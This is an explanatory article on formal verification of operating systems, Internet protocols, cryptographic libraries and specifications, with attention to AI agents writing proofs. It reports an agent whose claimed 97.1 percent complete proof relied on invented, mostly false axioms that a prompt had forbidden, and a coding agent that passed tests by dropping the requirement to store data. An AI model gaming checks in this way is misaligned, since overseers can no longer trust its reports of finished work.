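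### Verify it, rewrite it or confine it

Verifying Linux itself would benefit its users without making them switch systems. But a proof can't succeed until someone has fixed the bugs that violate its specification. The xv6 project found 10 kernel bugs in 6,657 lines, and at that rate Linux would have about 47,000. This estimate is rough, since Linux gets far more testing than a teaching kernel, but every fix would need a maintainer's attention. Someone else had reported the wrong frame size ten days before Runtime Verification did, and the proper fix grew to three patches. For now it makes more sense to prove weaker properties, such as memory safety, of the code most exposed to attack.

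Rewriting Linux in parts makes the proofs easier, as Keel and the camera parser illustrate. But the new code must still behave like the old code, and it shares memory with the remaining C. The new code's protection will depend on unverified C for a long time because so little of the kernel is in Rust. Rewriting is most worthwhile for small parsers of untrusted data, where bugs are common and the required behaviour is fairly clear.

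The third strategy is to leave Linux unverified and confine it by running it on a small verified kernel or hypervisor, a program that runs whole operating systems as guests. On many processors, the hardware translates a guest's memory addresses twice. Linux controls the first translation and the hypervisor controls the second. If the second translation never leads outside Linux's share of memory, no instruction that Linux executes can access any other memory. The IOMMU must impose the same limit on devices.

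This isolation theorem needs no specification of Linux, and it holds whatever options people choose or patches they install. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list two relevant projects besides seL4. SeKVM verified the core of a version of KVM, Linux's own hypervisor, for multicore Arm processors. PROSPER verified the part of an Arm hypervisor that controls Linux's access to memory. The best practical test of this strategy so far is the HACMS helicopter, which ran Linux in virtual machines on seL4.

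Confinement is therefore the best choice today for a machine whose critical functions can run outside Linux. It doesn't protect anything inside Linux, which can still crash, lose files or leak passwords from one program to another. A helicopter's engineers can move flight planning into a separate compartment. On a phone, messages, photos and banking apps normally share one Linux kernel, so protecting them from one another would require dividing them among several virtual machines or verifying much more of Linux.

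## What can be proved about the Internet

A theorem about the Internet can cover a single protocol, program or configuration, or a group of machines that work together. In each case, its value depends heavily on what it assumes about machines that strangers control. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the Internet's main protocols but can't make anyone follow them, and a network's operators usually can't see how neighboring networks are configured.

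### The design of TLS 1.3

TLS lets a browser and a server agree on secret keys over a network that neither trusts. Researchers used to look for flaws in each version after its release, and the IETF then patched them. For version 1.3, the IETF asked researchers to analyse the design before publishing it. That version went through 28 drafts, according to *It Takes a Village* (2025).

In the usual handshake, each side sends a fresh public number. Each then combines the other's number with a secret of its own, which gives both sides a shared secret. The server signs a hash of the messages so far with the private key that matches its certificate. It also sends a "Finished" message, a checksum that only someone with the shared secret can compute. The client can sign too, if the server asks.

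Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled draft 10 with Tamarin, the tool behind the WireGuard protocol proof. In models of this type the attacker controls the whole network, and can read, delete, replay, alter and invent messages. The attacker can also steal keys. If $a$ believes at time $t$ that it shares the key $k$ with $b$, the secrecy theorem for a handshake with fresh secrets is roughly

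$$\text{accept}(a, b, k, t) \ \land\ \text{no relevant theft before } t \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the attacker never learns } k$$

The relevant thefts are of $b$'s signing key, either side's fresh secret, or a key saved from an earlier connection. Stealing the signing key after $t$ doesn't help the attacker, so old traffic stays secret.

Draft 10 passed, but the researchers found an attack when they added a feature the IETF was planning, which let a server ask a client to sign later in the connection. The attacker, Charlie, runs a server that Alice uses and wants to impersonate her to another server, Bob.

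1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each pair saves a key for reconnecting quickly, $k_1$ for Alice and Charlie and $k_2$ for Charlie and Bob.
2. Alice reconnects using $k_1$, and Charlie reconnects to Bob using $k_2$. Charlie copies Alice's random number to Bob and Bob's to Alice, and recomputes each Finished message with the right key.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires the client's signature. Bob asks for the signature, and Charlie passes the request on to Alice.
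4. Alice signs a hash of the handshake messages. The hash leaves out the Finished messages, so it is the same for both connections. Charlie forwards the signature, and Bob accepts Charlie as Alice.

Draft 11 added the Finished messages to the data the client signs. These messages depend on $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the two hashes no longer match. Someone had already suggested this change, but the working group hadn't known that security depended on it.

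*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, presents a later model that covers every type of handshake in draft 21 and any number of simultaneous connections. The team spent about three months on it and modelled six of the eight security properties the draft claimed. They left out protection of the participants' identities and protection against downgrade attacks, which trick both sides into using weaker encryption or an older version of the protocol.

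They also found a problem that violated none of the claimed properties. A server may reject a client's certificate without telling the client and continue the connection. Suppose a server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client with no notice of the rejection could send sensitive data, which the server would write to the log. The working group decided not to change this, so applications have to handle it.

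### What the TLS proofs assume about encryption

Tamarin treats encryption as perfect. An encrypted message is a sealed term that only the right key opens, so the model contains no attacker who guesses part of a key or exploits a weak cipher. Cryptographers prefer a computational model, in which keys are strings of bits and the attacker guesses them with some small probability. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi (2017), in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, produced the first machine-checked proof of this type for TLS 1.3, covering draft 18. Leaving out factors that depend on the number of connections, such a result has the form

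$$\Pr[\text{break the protocol}] \;\le\; \sum_i \Pr[\text{break assumption } i] \;+\; \text{a tiny chance of guessing}$$

The assumptions concern the basic cryptographic methods. One is that nobody can recover a secret number from the matching public one. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a large quantum computer would make this one false. The IETF and others are therefore adding post-quantum methods such as ML-KEM, and the new combinations need new proofs. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* (Bhargavan, 2025) recounts that when Signal added such a method to its messaging protocol, researchers found weaknesses in the written design and proved a corrected version, all within a month.

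*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) replaced the 2018 text of the standard in July. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Takes on TLS 1.3* (2026) checked 19 properties of the new text and found no attack on 16. The other three failed as expected, for instance because the model included a deliberate leak of the key that protected a message. This is weaker evidence than the Tamarin proof, because the search allowed only two simultaneous sessions per participant and can miss attacks even within that limit.

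### Verified cryptography in wide use

Formal proof has gone furthest in the Internet's encryption code. This code has published standards that can serve as specifications, its functions are fairly small, and a few libraries serve a huge number of users. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) lists where verified code has been deployed, as does Bhargavan.

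| Project | Where people use it |
|---|---|
| HACL* | Firefox, WireGuard, Python |
| Fiat Cryptography | BoringSSL, Google's encryption library, and through it Chrome and Android |
| AWS-LC | Many Amazon services |
| libcrux | Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH |
| SymCrypt | Windows, Azure Linux |
| curve25519-dalek | Signal |

By 2019, about half of the encrypted web connections that browsers opened used Fiat's code. Python gained 15,000 lines of verified cryptography in 2025, according to Protzenko.

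These projects also contain a lot of unverified code. BoringSSL uses Fiat's arithmetic for the two most common elliptic curves, but *GCD* (2026) notes that BoringSSL's routine for greatest common divisors is handwritten C. The Fiat team proved a port of that routine correct, but not the C itself. Most of Microsoft's SymCrypt library is still in C and assembly.

Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, some of it deployed and some experimental. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, about 14 for each line of Rust, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs. The researchers estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. The verified code is often faster than the C version, so speed is no longer a general reason to avoid verified code.

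One of the bugs they found shows how badly a single number can go wrong. A Rust implementation of FrodoKEM, another post-quantum method, compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if not. It can't stop at the first difference, because the time it took would reveal where the difference was. Instead it collects every differing bit into a 16-bit number $\delta$, which is 0 only if the arrays are equal, and computes

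$$\left\lfloor \frac{(\delta - 1) \bmod 2^{32}}{2^{8}} \right\rfloor \bmod 2^8$$

For $\delta = 0$ this correctly gives 255. But $\delta = 65{,}535$ also gives 255, so the function reports that two different arrays are equal. When long arrays differ in many places, the collected bits are likely to be all ones, which makes $\delta$ equal to 65,535. Dividing by $2^{16}$ instead fixes the bug. Without the fix, the program could return a value that depends on a secret even after a security check failed.

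The SymCrypt theorems show that the code returns correct results and doesn't crash, but they don't cover timing. Other projects check some aspects of timing separately. Bhargavan describes a rule that forbids dividing secret numbers, because division takes longer for some values than for others. Enforcing the rule exposed KyberSlash, a timing leak in several implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor.

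Agents have also made older results much cheaper to reproduce. Three people spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, the elliptic-curve library that Signal uses. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a new proof in 11.4 hours for \$467. The comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because people had already written the specifications of the library's public functions and a set of trusted mathematical facts. An earlier run was reported as 97.1 percent complete, but 11 of its "proofs" relied on axioms the agent had invented, almost all of them false. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but nothing enforced the rule. The final system checks for them automatically.

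### From encryption to a whole TLS program

A TLS program also has to parse certificates, keep track of each connection and handle errors. Project Everest aimed to build verified drop-in replacements for the software behind secure web connections, according to its 2025 retrospective on nearly nine years of work. The project produced widely used components, including HACL*, but its TLS program, miTLS, never displaced OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that developers would have to rewrite applications to use miTLS, because its functions differ from OpenSSL's.

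Verifying OpenSSL itself was too much work. Bhargavan estimates that each component took many student-years and that 90 percent of the time went into proving memory safety for C and assembly. Rust's compiler now does most of that work. For Bert13, a TLS 1.3 program written in Rust, one tool proves that the program parses messages correctly and doesn't panic, and another extracts a model of the protocol from the code and proves the model secure. The proofs therefore cover the program as well as its design, though Bert13 is much smaller than OpenSSL.

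### Checking one network's configuration

Correct programs can still send data to the wrong place if someone misconfigures the network. Routers use tables of rules to forward packets, which are small blocks of data. A network verifier treats these tables as a program and computes which packets can reach which machines.

Suppose a company has three routers, A, B and C, and uses the addresses 0 to 199. Traffic from outside enters at A. The database has addresses 150 to 199, and no outside packet should reach it.

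| Router | Rules |
|---|---|
| A | Send 0–159 to B, drop 160–199 |
| B | Deliver 0–99 to the web servers, send 100–199 to C |
| C | Deliver 100–149 to the mail servers and 150–199 to the database |

The verifier follows whole sets of packets instead of single ones:

1. The packets that reach B are those addressed to 0–159.
2. Of these, B sends on the ones addressed to 100–199, so 100–159 reach C.
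3. Of these, C delivers 150–159 to the database.

The last set isn't empty, so the requirement fails, and a packet to address 150 is a counterexample. Someone typed 160 at router A instead of 150. With the right number, only 100–149 reach C, and the database gets nothing. Equivalently, a solver can look for an address $d$ with

$$0 \le d \le 159 \ \ \land\ \ 100 \le d \le 199 \ \ \land\ \ 150 \le d \le 199$$

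Real rules also depend on the sender's address, the port numbers and the type of traffic. All the fields together come to 104 bits, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$ combinations, which is too many to test one by one, but sets and solvers handle them well. Large cloud companies do this routinely. Amazon uses solvers to check, among other things, whether a customer's access rules let outsiders read private files, and Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the solvers were answering a billion queries a day.

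The result applies only to the tables the verifier read. If a cable fails, the routers compute new tables, and a packet may take a path that bypasses the filter. Stronger tools start from the instructions that generate the tables and check every combination of, say, two failures.

### Routing between networks

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Each network uses its own policy to choose among the routes its neighbours offer. These policies often reflect confidential contracts, so no verifier has access to all of them.

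This matters because policies that are sensible separately can conflict. Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 can each reach a destination directly, but 1 prefers to go through 2, 2 prefers to go through 3, and 3 prefers to go through 1. Each accepts a detour only if that neighbour is using its own direct route. Let $x_i$ be true if network $i$ uses its direct route. A stable outcome requires

$$x_1 = \neg x_2, \qquad x_2 = \neg x_3, \qquad x_3 = \neg x_1$$

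Substituting gives $x_1 = \neg x_1$, so no stable outcome exists. The three networks may keep changing their routes forever, even if every router follows BGP perfectly.

In 2001, Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford proved that Internet routing reaches a stable state if networks follow three rules that make commercial sense. Each network prefers routes through its paying customers, it passes routes from its suppliers and peers only to its customers, and no network is indirectly its own supplier. But the proof assumes that independently run networks all follow these rules, and nobody can check that they do.

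BGP also doesn't verify that an announcement is true. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route to its addresses. The announcement spread, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. A proof that the other routers implemented BGP correctly would not have prevented the outage, because they were following the protocol using false information.

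### IronFleet and groups of machines

Large Internet services keep copies of their data on several machines so that the services survive when one machine fails. In 2015, Microsoft researchers in the IronFleet project verified a library that keeps such copies in agreement and a store that spreads data over many machines.

For the library, the top specification describes a single machine that handles one request at a time. A refinement proof shows that the group of machines always behaves like that one machine. A central part of the proof is that the group can't make two conflicting decisions. If there are $2f+1$ machines and every decision needs $f+1$ votes, two conflicting decisions would need $2f+2$ votes, so at least one machine would have to vote for both, which the program never does.

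The machines also run at the same time, so their actions can occur in a vast number of possible orders. IronFleet's programs therefore receive all the messages for a step before sending any. Once a machine has finished receiving, nothing elsewhere can affect the rest of its step, and until it sends, its step can't affect other machines. The proof can then treat each step as if it happened in an instant.

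The researchers also proved liveness, which the xv6 project did not. Here liveness means that a client that keeps sending its request eventually gets a reply. No program could guarantee this on a network that loses every message, so the theorem assumes that, from some point on, a majority of the machines keep running and their messages arrive within a fixed time. The safety proof relies on much weaker assumptions. The network may lose, delay, repeat or reorder messages, but it may not alter them or forge the sender's address. Ruling out alteration and forgery is reasonable inside a data centre but much less so on the open Internet.

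The project took about 3.7 person-years, including the time spent developing the method. It produced about 5,000 lines of program and 39,000 lines of proof, or about 8 lines of proof per line of program.

None of the large AI-written proofs described so far covers a group of machines on a network. Agents have dealt with several of the ingredients, such as concurrency and power failures in xv6. They have also proved a form of liveness in a simpler setting. ML-KEM fills an array with random numbers below 3,329 by reading a stream and discarding numbers that are too large, which in principle might never end. As Ho and colleagues explain, an agent proved that it does end:

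1. The stream comes from applying a reversible scrambling function to a block of 1,600 bits again and again. There are finitely many blocks, so the sequence must eventually return to its starting block.
2. The starting block contains 43 groups of three zero bytes, and each group gives two zeros, which are small enough to keep.
3. Each full cycle therefore adds at least 86 numbers, and three cycles fill the 256 places.

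A full cycle could take far longer than the age of the universe, but the proof needs only a finite limit. The agent wrote its 1,400 lines in under an hour. Liveness is harder to prove for a group of machines because it depends on timing and failures as well as the program. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) includes a verified version of IronFleet's store in its catalogue, which at least gives agents an example to work from.

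### Joining proofs together

Signal Shot, a joint project of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. Tegmark describes separate stages for verifying the protocols and individual functions, followed by a stage that connects the two and a final stage that covers managing sessions and combining protocols. The later stages need a way to join theorems.

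The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component's proof assumes that the others behave in a certain way, and guarantees something in return. This looks circular, but for safety properties induction makes it sound. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the guarantees of two components. If both hold at the start, and

$$G_1 \text{ and } G_2 \text{ hold up to step } n \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{component 1 keeps } G_1 \text{ at step } n+1$$

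and the same is true of component 2 and $G_2$, then both guarantees hold forever. The CertiKOS proof combined its cores in this way. Microsoft does something similar for the Azure cloud. It checks each router's table against a small contract for that router, and the contracts together imply that traffic gets where it should.

Liveness needs more care. If two programs each guarantee to send a message after receiving one from the other, both programs wait forever even though their proofs are correct.

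The method also requires someone to prove every guarantee. Microsoft can do that for Azure because it owns all the routers. On the Internet, component 2 may be unverified or belong to an attacker, and then the induction fails at the first step where it misbehaves. In IronFleet's library, a single machine that votes for two conflicting decisions can make the copies disagree. Other protocols assume that at most $f$ machines misbehave this way, instead of assuming that none do. They need $3f+1$ machines and $2f+1$ votes per decision, so any two decisions share at least $f+1$ voters, and at least one of those follows the protocol.

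TLS makes no assumption about the network, but it does assume that the other participant will keep secrets, which no protocol can enforce. In Symbolic Software's model, a client sends its encrypted identity to a server with a valid certificate, and the attacker learns the identity because he has the certificate's private key. TLS still worked as intended, since it delivered the message only to a holder of that key.

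### The Facebook outage of 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the Internet for about six hours. According to Meta, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug.

Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, then became unreachable without any further bug. They are spread over many smaller sites. If a site can't reach the data centres, it stops announcing itself through BGP, so that users go to a healthy site instead. That day every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, although the name servers were still running. Engineers also lost many of the internal tools they would normally use for repairs, because those tools depended on the same name servers.

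Someone could have proved that each site follows its rule:

$$\text{site } i \text{ announces itself} \iff \text{site } i \text{ can reach a data centre}$$

The company also needed at least one site to stay reachable. This follows from the rule only if the sites don't all lose contact at the same time. An assume-guarantee proof would have required someone to write that assumption down. The proof wouldn't have made the assumption true, but engineers might then have asked what happens when it fails.

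### What partial adoption buys

Nobody will replace all of the Internet's software at once, so the first people to adopt verified code benefit most from theorems that assume nothing about other machines. A proof that a server stays memory-safe on every possible message protects that server immediately, even if every other machine on the Internet is hostile.

Proving that a connection is secret requires verified code at both ends. If half of all clients and half of all servers ran verified code, and connections paired them at random, only a quarter of connections would have verified code at both ends. Real traffic is much more concentrated, which helps because a company that changes the library in a popular browser or cloud service changes one end of a large share of the world's connections.

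Routing benefits build up more slowly. Address owners can now sign statements of which network may announce their addresses, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with them. A network that rejects these announcements avoids sending its own traffic to an impostor, at least over links it controls, and a large carrier that rejects them also protects the smaller networks that buy service from it. But the signature covers only the network where a route starts. It doesn't authenticate the rest of the route or include any network's routing policy, so routes can still leak or oscillate between networks even when every router works correctly.

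## Writing the specification and checking that it is right

*OSVBENCH*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, reports that writing seL4's formal specification took 7 person-months. The proof work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, so the specification was about 5 percent of the total. If agents cut the proof work to a hundredth, the proof would take about six person-weeks and the specification would be more than 80 percent of the total. Agents can help write specifications too, but people still have to decide what they want the software to do.

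No proof can show that a specification matches what people want. A proof connects one formal statement to another, so such a proof would need a formal statement of what people want. That statement would be another specification that needed checking, so at some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it is right.

### How specifications fail

A specification that is too weak accepts wrong programs. Suppose a sorting program turns a list $x$ into a list $y$. An obvious requirement is

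$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \cdots \le y_{|y|}$$

If the specification of a sorting program only requires the output $y$ to be in order, the program can return the empty list for any input $x$. Requiring $|y| = |x|$ rules that out, but the program could still turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. Requiring every value in $y$ to appear in $x$ as well still allows 1, 1, 3. The full requirement is that $y$ is in order and contains each value exactly as often as $x$ does.

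The order of "every" and "some" also matters. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from the theorem that a continuous function reaches a maximum on certain sets. In the theorem, some point $x$ has $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$. With the order swapped, every $y$ has some $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$, which is true of any function because $x$ can be $y$ itself.

Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable, since $P \Rightarrow Q$ is true whenever $P$ is false. Tolmach and Klaus quote a case from Cornish and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, who gave AI translators deliberately wrong steps. One step was "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$", where the right answer is 45. An AI model called Kimina produced this Lean statement:

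```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Here `ℕ` makes $x$ a natural number, and no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false conclusion is provable. A precondition that no caller can meet has the same effect on a theorem about a program. The xv6 agents' vacuous crash-safety theorem was also provable because of a bad assumption.

If the model is wrong, the theorem is about a different program. In an AI-written description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of machines, the votes that a machine had received formed a set $V$. A vote for $v$ from machine $a$ changed it to

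$$V' = V \cup \{(a, v)\}$$

The real code keeps a table with one entry per machine, so a new vote replaces the old one. If $a$ votes for 1 and then for 2, the description keeps both votes but the code keeps only the second, so a theorem about the description may not hold for the code.

Sometimes every line of a specification is right but a requirement is missing. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed its tests. A formal specification could have the same gap. Suppose it requires only that

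$$\text{put}(k, v) \ \text{ followed by } \ \text{get}(k) \ \text{ returns } v$$

A program that keeps everything in memory satisfies this specification but loses all its data when the power fails, so the specification also has to cover a restart between the two calls. This kind of specification error is the hardest to find because a reviewer has to notice that a requirement is missing.

A specification can also be too strong. This usually does less harm, because a correct program then fails to verify and someone investigates. But a precondition that is too strong excludes legal inputs from the theorem without making the program's proof fail.

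### Where specifications come from

A published standard is usually the best source for a specification, because experts have argued over it and other programs already follow it. But most standards are in English, so someone still has to translate them into a formal language, and they cover only what different programs must agree on. They can also be wrong, as the TLS 1.3 drafts were.

Where no standard exists, a reference implementation can define correct behaviour, as CPython does for Python. Someone then has to describe that behaviour formally, and AI models often describe what they expect the system to do rather than what it does. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 11 real systems. An AI model reads a system's source code and describes it in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. The benchmark then records the real system's behaviour and checks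 whether the description produces the same next state when given the same starting state and action.

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) summarises results in which leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax, but about 46 percent on agreement with the real system and 41 percent on invariants written by experts. When asked to describe etcd's version of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper. Tolmach and Klaus note that this specification passed every check but "had little to do with Etcd".

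An older version of a program is a more convenient source for a specification, since a tool can generate the specification from it. For lf-lean, Theorem Labs built one generator that produced a specification for translating each of the 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean. The hard part was defining when a statement and its translation are the same. Mathematicians often treat two objects as equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back. By that definition all true statements are equivalent, so "True" would be a valid translation of a true statement such as "my C++ compiler is correct". The generator therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

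Agents translated 97 percent of the statements without help. People solved six of the others in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. This approach works well for translation and optimisation, but it can't specify a new feature, and it keeps old mistakes such as the camera parser's wrong frame size.

Developers' tests can also serve, as when Anthropic turned fuzz tests into theorems, but the theorem then covers only what the tests exercise.

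A plain-language description can cover anything, including new features. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, prompts developers to describe what their program should do and records their answers in plain language. It translates the parts it can into Verus specifications and leaves the rest to tests. Two reviewers must approve the stated intent, and the tool returns any contradictions to the developers to resolve.

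*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) separates two ways that translation can go wrong. The AI model may misread a clear sentence, or the sentence may have more than one meaning. For example, given the list 1, 1, 2, "Return the values that are not duplicates" could mean returning 1, 2 or only 2. A better model can fix misreadings, but only the person who wrote an ambiguous sentence can settle what it means.

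### How well AI models write them

OSVBench tests how well AI models write specifications for the Hyperkernel operating system, and the best model scored 55.1 percent. It has 245 tasks, each about one of 49 system calls. The model receives a correct description of the call, the call's code, and five worked examples, and writes a function that gives the kernel's state after the call. In 196 tasks the code contains one to five bugs, which the specification should not copy. To grade an answer, Li and colleagues run Hyperkernel's verifier on several versions of the kernel, some of them faulty. They count the answer as correct only if the verifier reaches the same verdicts with it as with an expert's specification.

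| AI model | All tasks | Tasks with correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 46.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.9% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.2% | 34.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.1% | 22.4% |
| o1 | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| o3-mini | 22.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 10.2% |
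| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.9% | 4.1% |

Bugs in the code lowered the score in 53 of 60 comparisons. (Four of DeepSeek-R1's scores by type of bug are identical to o1's, which looks like a copying error.) All five AI models that Li and colleagues retested without worked examples scored zero. These models are now very old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In a newer benchmark, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write Verus specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent right, other leading AI models 51.1 to 57.8 percent, and open-weight models at most 25.5 percent. Agents often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program. Contest problems are also much easier to specify than system calls, because their descriptions are complete and each program runs alone.

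The specification matters most when the code is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications written by three AI models, including GPT-5.5. The models were given a written requirement and a C program that might not meet it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, and a good specification should make verification fail for those.

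Some wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak, and others because the specification described what the code did instead of what it was required to do. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but starts its search from 0, so it returns 0 for the list −5, −3. An AI model that reads the code may specify "the largest of 0 and the numbers in the list", and the wrong program passes. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem. HoarePrompt, a method that reasons about programs in ordinary language, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

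Translating mathematics has similar problems. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose Lean statements compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 percent of the time. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) reports that adding its system to Claude Code raised the share of semantically correct results from 41.9 to 79.8 percent.

### Sixteen bug fixes

In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. Cherny reported that a couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Some readers concluded that verifying software now took only a prompt, but others replied that nobody knew what had been proved.

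Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does formal verification, think the critics were half right. The bugs were real, and formalising code is a good way to find bugs because the AI model has to spell out its assumptions. But Claude had written its own description of the code from reading it, and the proofs could succeed even if that description omitted an error path or wrongly assumed that a function never calls back into its caller.

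This explains why the run was much better evidence of bugs than of correctness. Developers can confirm a suspected bug in the real program, even if a faulty description led them to it, but they have no such test for a theorem that no bug exists.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically, using defined rules for its language. Fixing an error in a rule can then fix it for every program. An easier check is to run the formal description and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. For a concurrent design, an abstract description may be more useful, but someone then has to show that the code follows it. People also have to choose which property to prove. For a queue shared by several threads, it could be memory safety, first-in-first-out order, or a guarantee that some thread always makes progress.

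### A theorem about translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful translation from natural language is "harder than any computational problem". Their example starts with a list of all polynomials $p_0, p_1, \ldots$ with integer coefficients in the variables $n, x_1, \ldots, x_k$, where $k \ge 9$. A textbook picks one of them, $p_e$. For some values of $n$, it may be impossible to satisfy

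$$p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$$

with any choice of natural numbers for the other variables, and the textbook calls the smallest such value $n_e$. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The equation is trivial, but $n_e$ may not exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the passage. It therefore has to decide whether

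$$\exists n \ \ \forall x_1, \ldots, x_k: \quad p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) \ne 0$$

No program can decide this for every $e$. The proof uses the known result that a polynomial with nine unknowns can be built to have a solution exactly when a given program halts on input $n$. The formula can therefore express that some input makes the program run forever. Even a machine that could always tell whether a program halts on a given input couldn't settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs to check.

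Definitions with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" produce harder questions, and "harder than any computational problem" means here that this difficulty has no upper limit. A translator that always gave a correct answer would have to solve problems at every level of this hierarchy.

Lean doesn't catch the mistake. If $p_e = x_1 + x_2 - n$, every $n$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ doesn't exist. But the Lean function `sInf`, which finds the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 for an empty set. A translation that uses `sInf` makes $r_e$ equal to 1, and Lean accepts the equation. This default could also hide a mistake in a software specification.

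The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text and never answers "I don't know". It doesn't show that any particular specification is hard to translate. It also depends on what counts as a faithful translation. A translator could write "if $n_e$ exists, then the equation holds" without deciding whether $n_e$ exists.

For software, people can avoid the problem by writing the specification formally from the start. A verifier can require a proof that $n_e$ exists before anyone uses it. The theorem then doesn't apply because there is no text to translate, although the formal statement may still not be what people want.

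Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in practice. In OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, one written estimate uses four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, but it doesn't verify every step of the written proof. Such mismatches hardly matter for software, because users rely on the theorem and not on an English account of its proof.

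Mistranslated statements and definitions matter much more. In 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. For one of the books, Meta reported formalising 56 percent of the target statements, but a Lean user who examined those formalisations couldn't find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful to the books.

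### Checking a specification

One way to test a specification is to prove consequences it should have. For example, a sorted list should be as long as the original, but an attempt to prove this from the weak sorting specification will fail. The seL4 team did this on a larger scale when it proved integrity and confidentiality from the abstract specification. Finding one input that satisfies all of a specification's assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other.

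Hyperkernel requires a second, higher-level specification for this purpose. It lists properties $P$ that every state must have, for example that a page of memory has a valid owner exactly when it isn't free. If $t$ is the specified step from state $\sigma$ on input $i$, the verifier proves

$$P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; P(t(\sigma, i))$$

This catches a specification that would allocate a free page without marking it as used, but it can't catch violations of properties that nobody listed.

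People can also run a specification on examples. Agarwal and colleagues compile Verus specifications into ordinary Rust functions that accept or reject a test case. They illustrate the four kinds of test with a program that should return the first position of $k$ in a sorted array, counting from 0, or −1 if $k$ is absent.

| Test case | What the specification should do | Faulty specification that fails |
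|---|---|---|
| Array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept the input | Requires each number to be larger than the last |
| Array 3, 2, 3 | Reject the input | Checks only the array's length |
| First array, $k = 24$, answer −1 | Accept the answer | Allows only positions in the array |
| First array, $k = 20$, answer 3 | Reject the answer, since the first 20 is at position 1 | Requires only that the position contains $k$ |

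Their tests include inputs that contestants designed to break one another's programs, and these inputs exposed bad specifications that the official tests missed. An AI model acting as judge missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests found. Success rates also fell as the researchers added tests, so even 77.8 percent may be too high.

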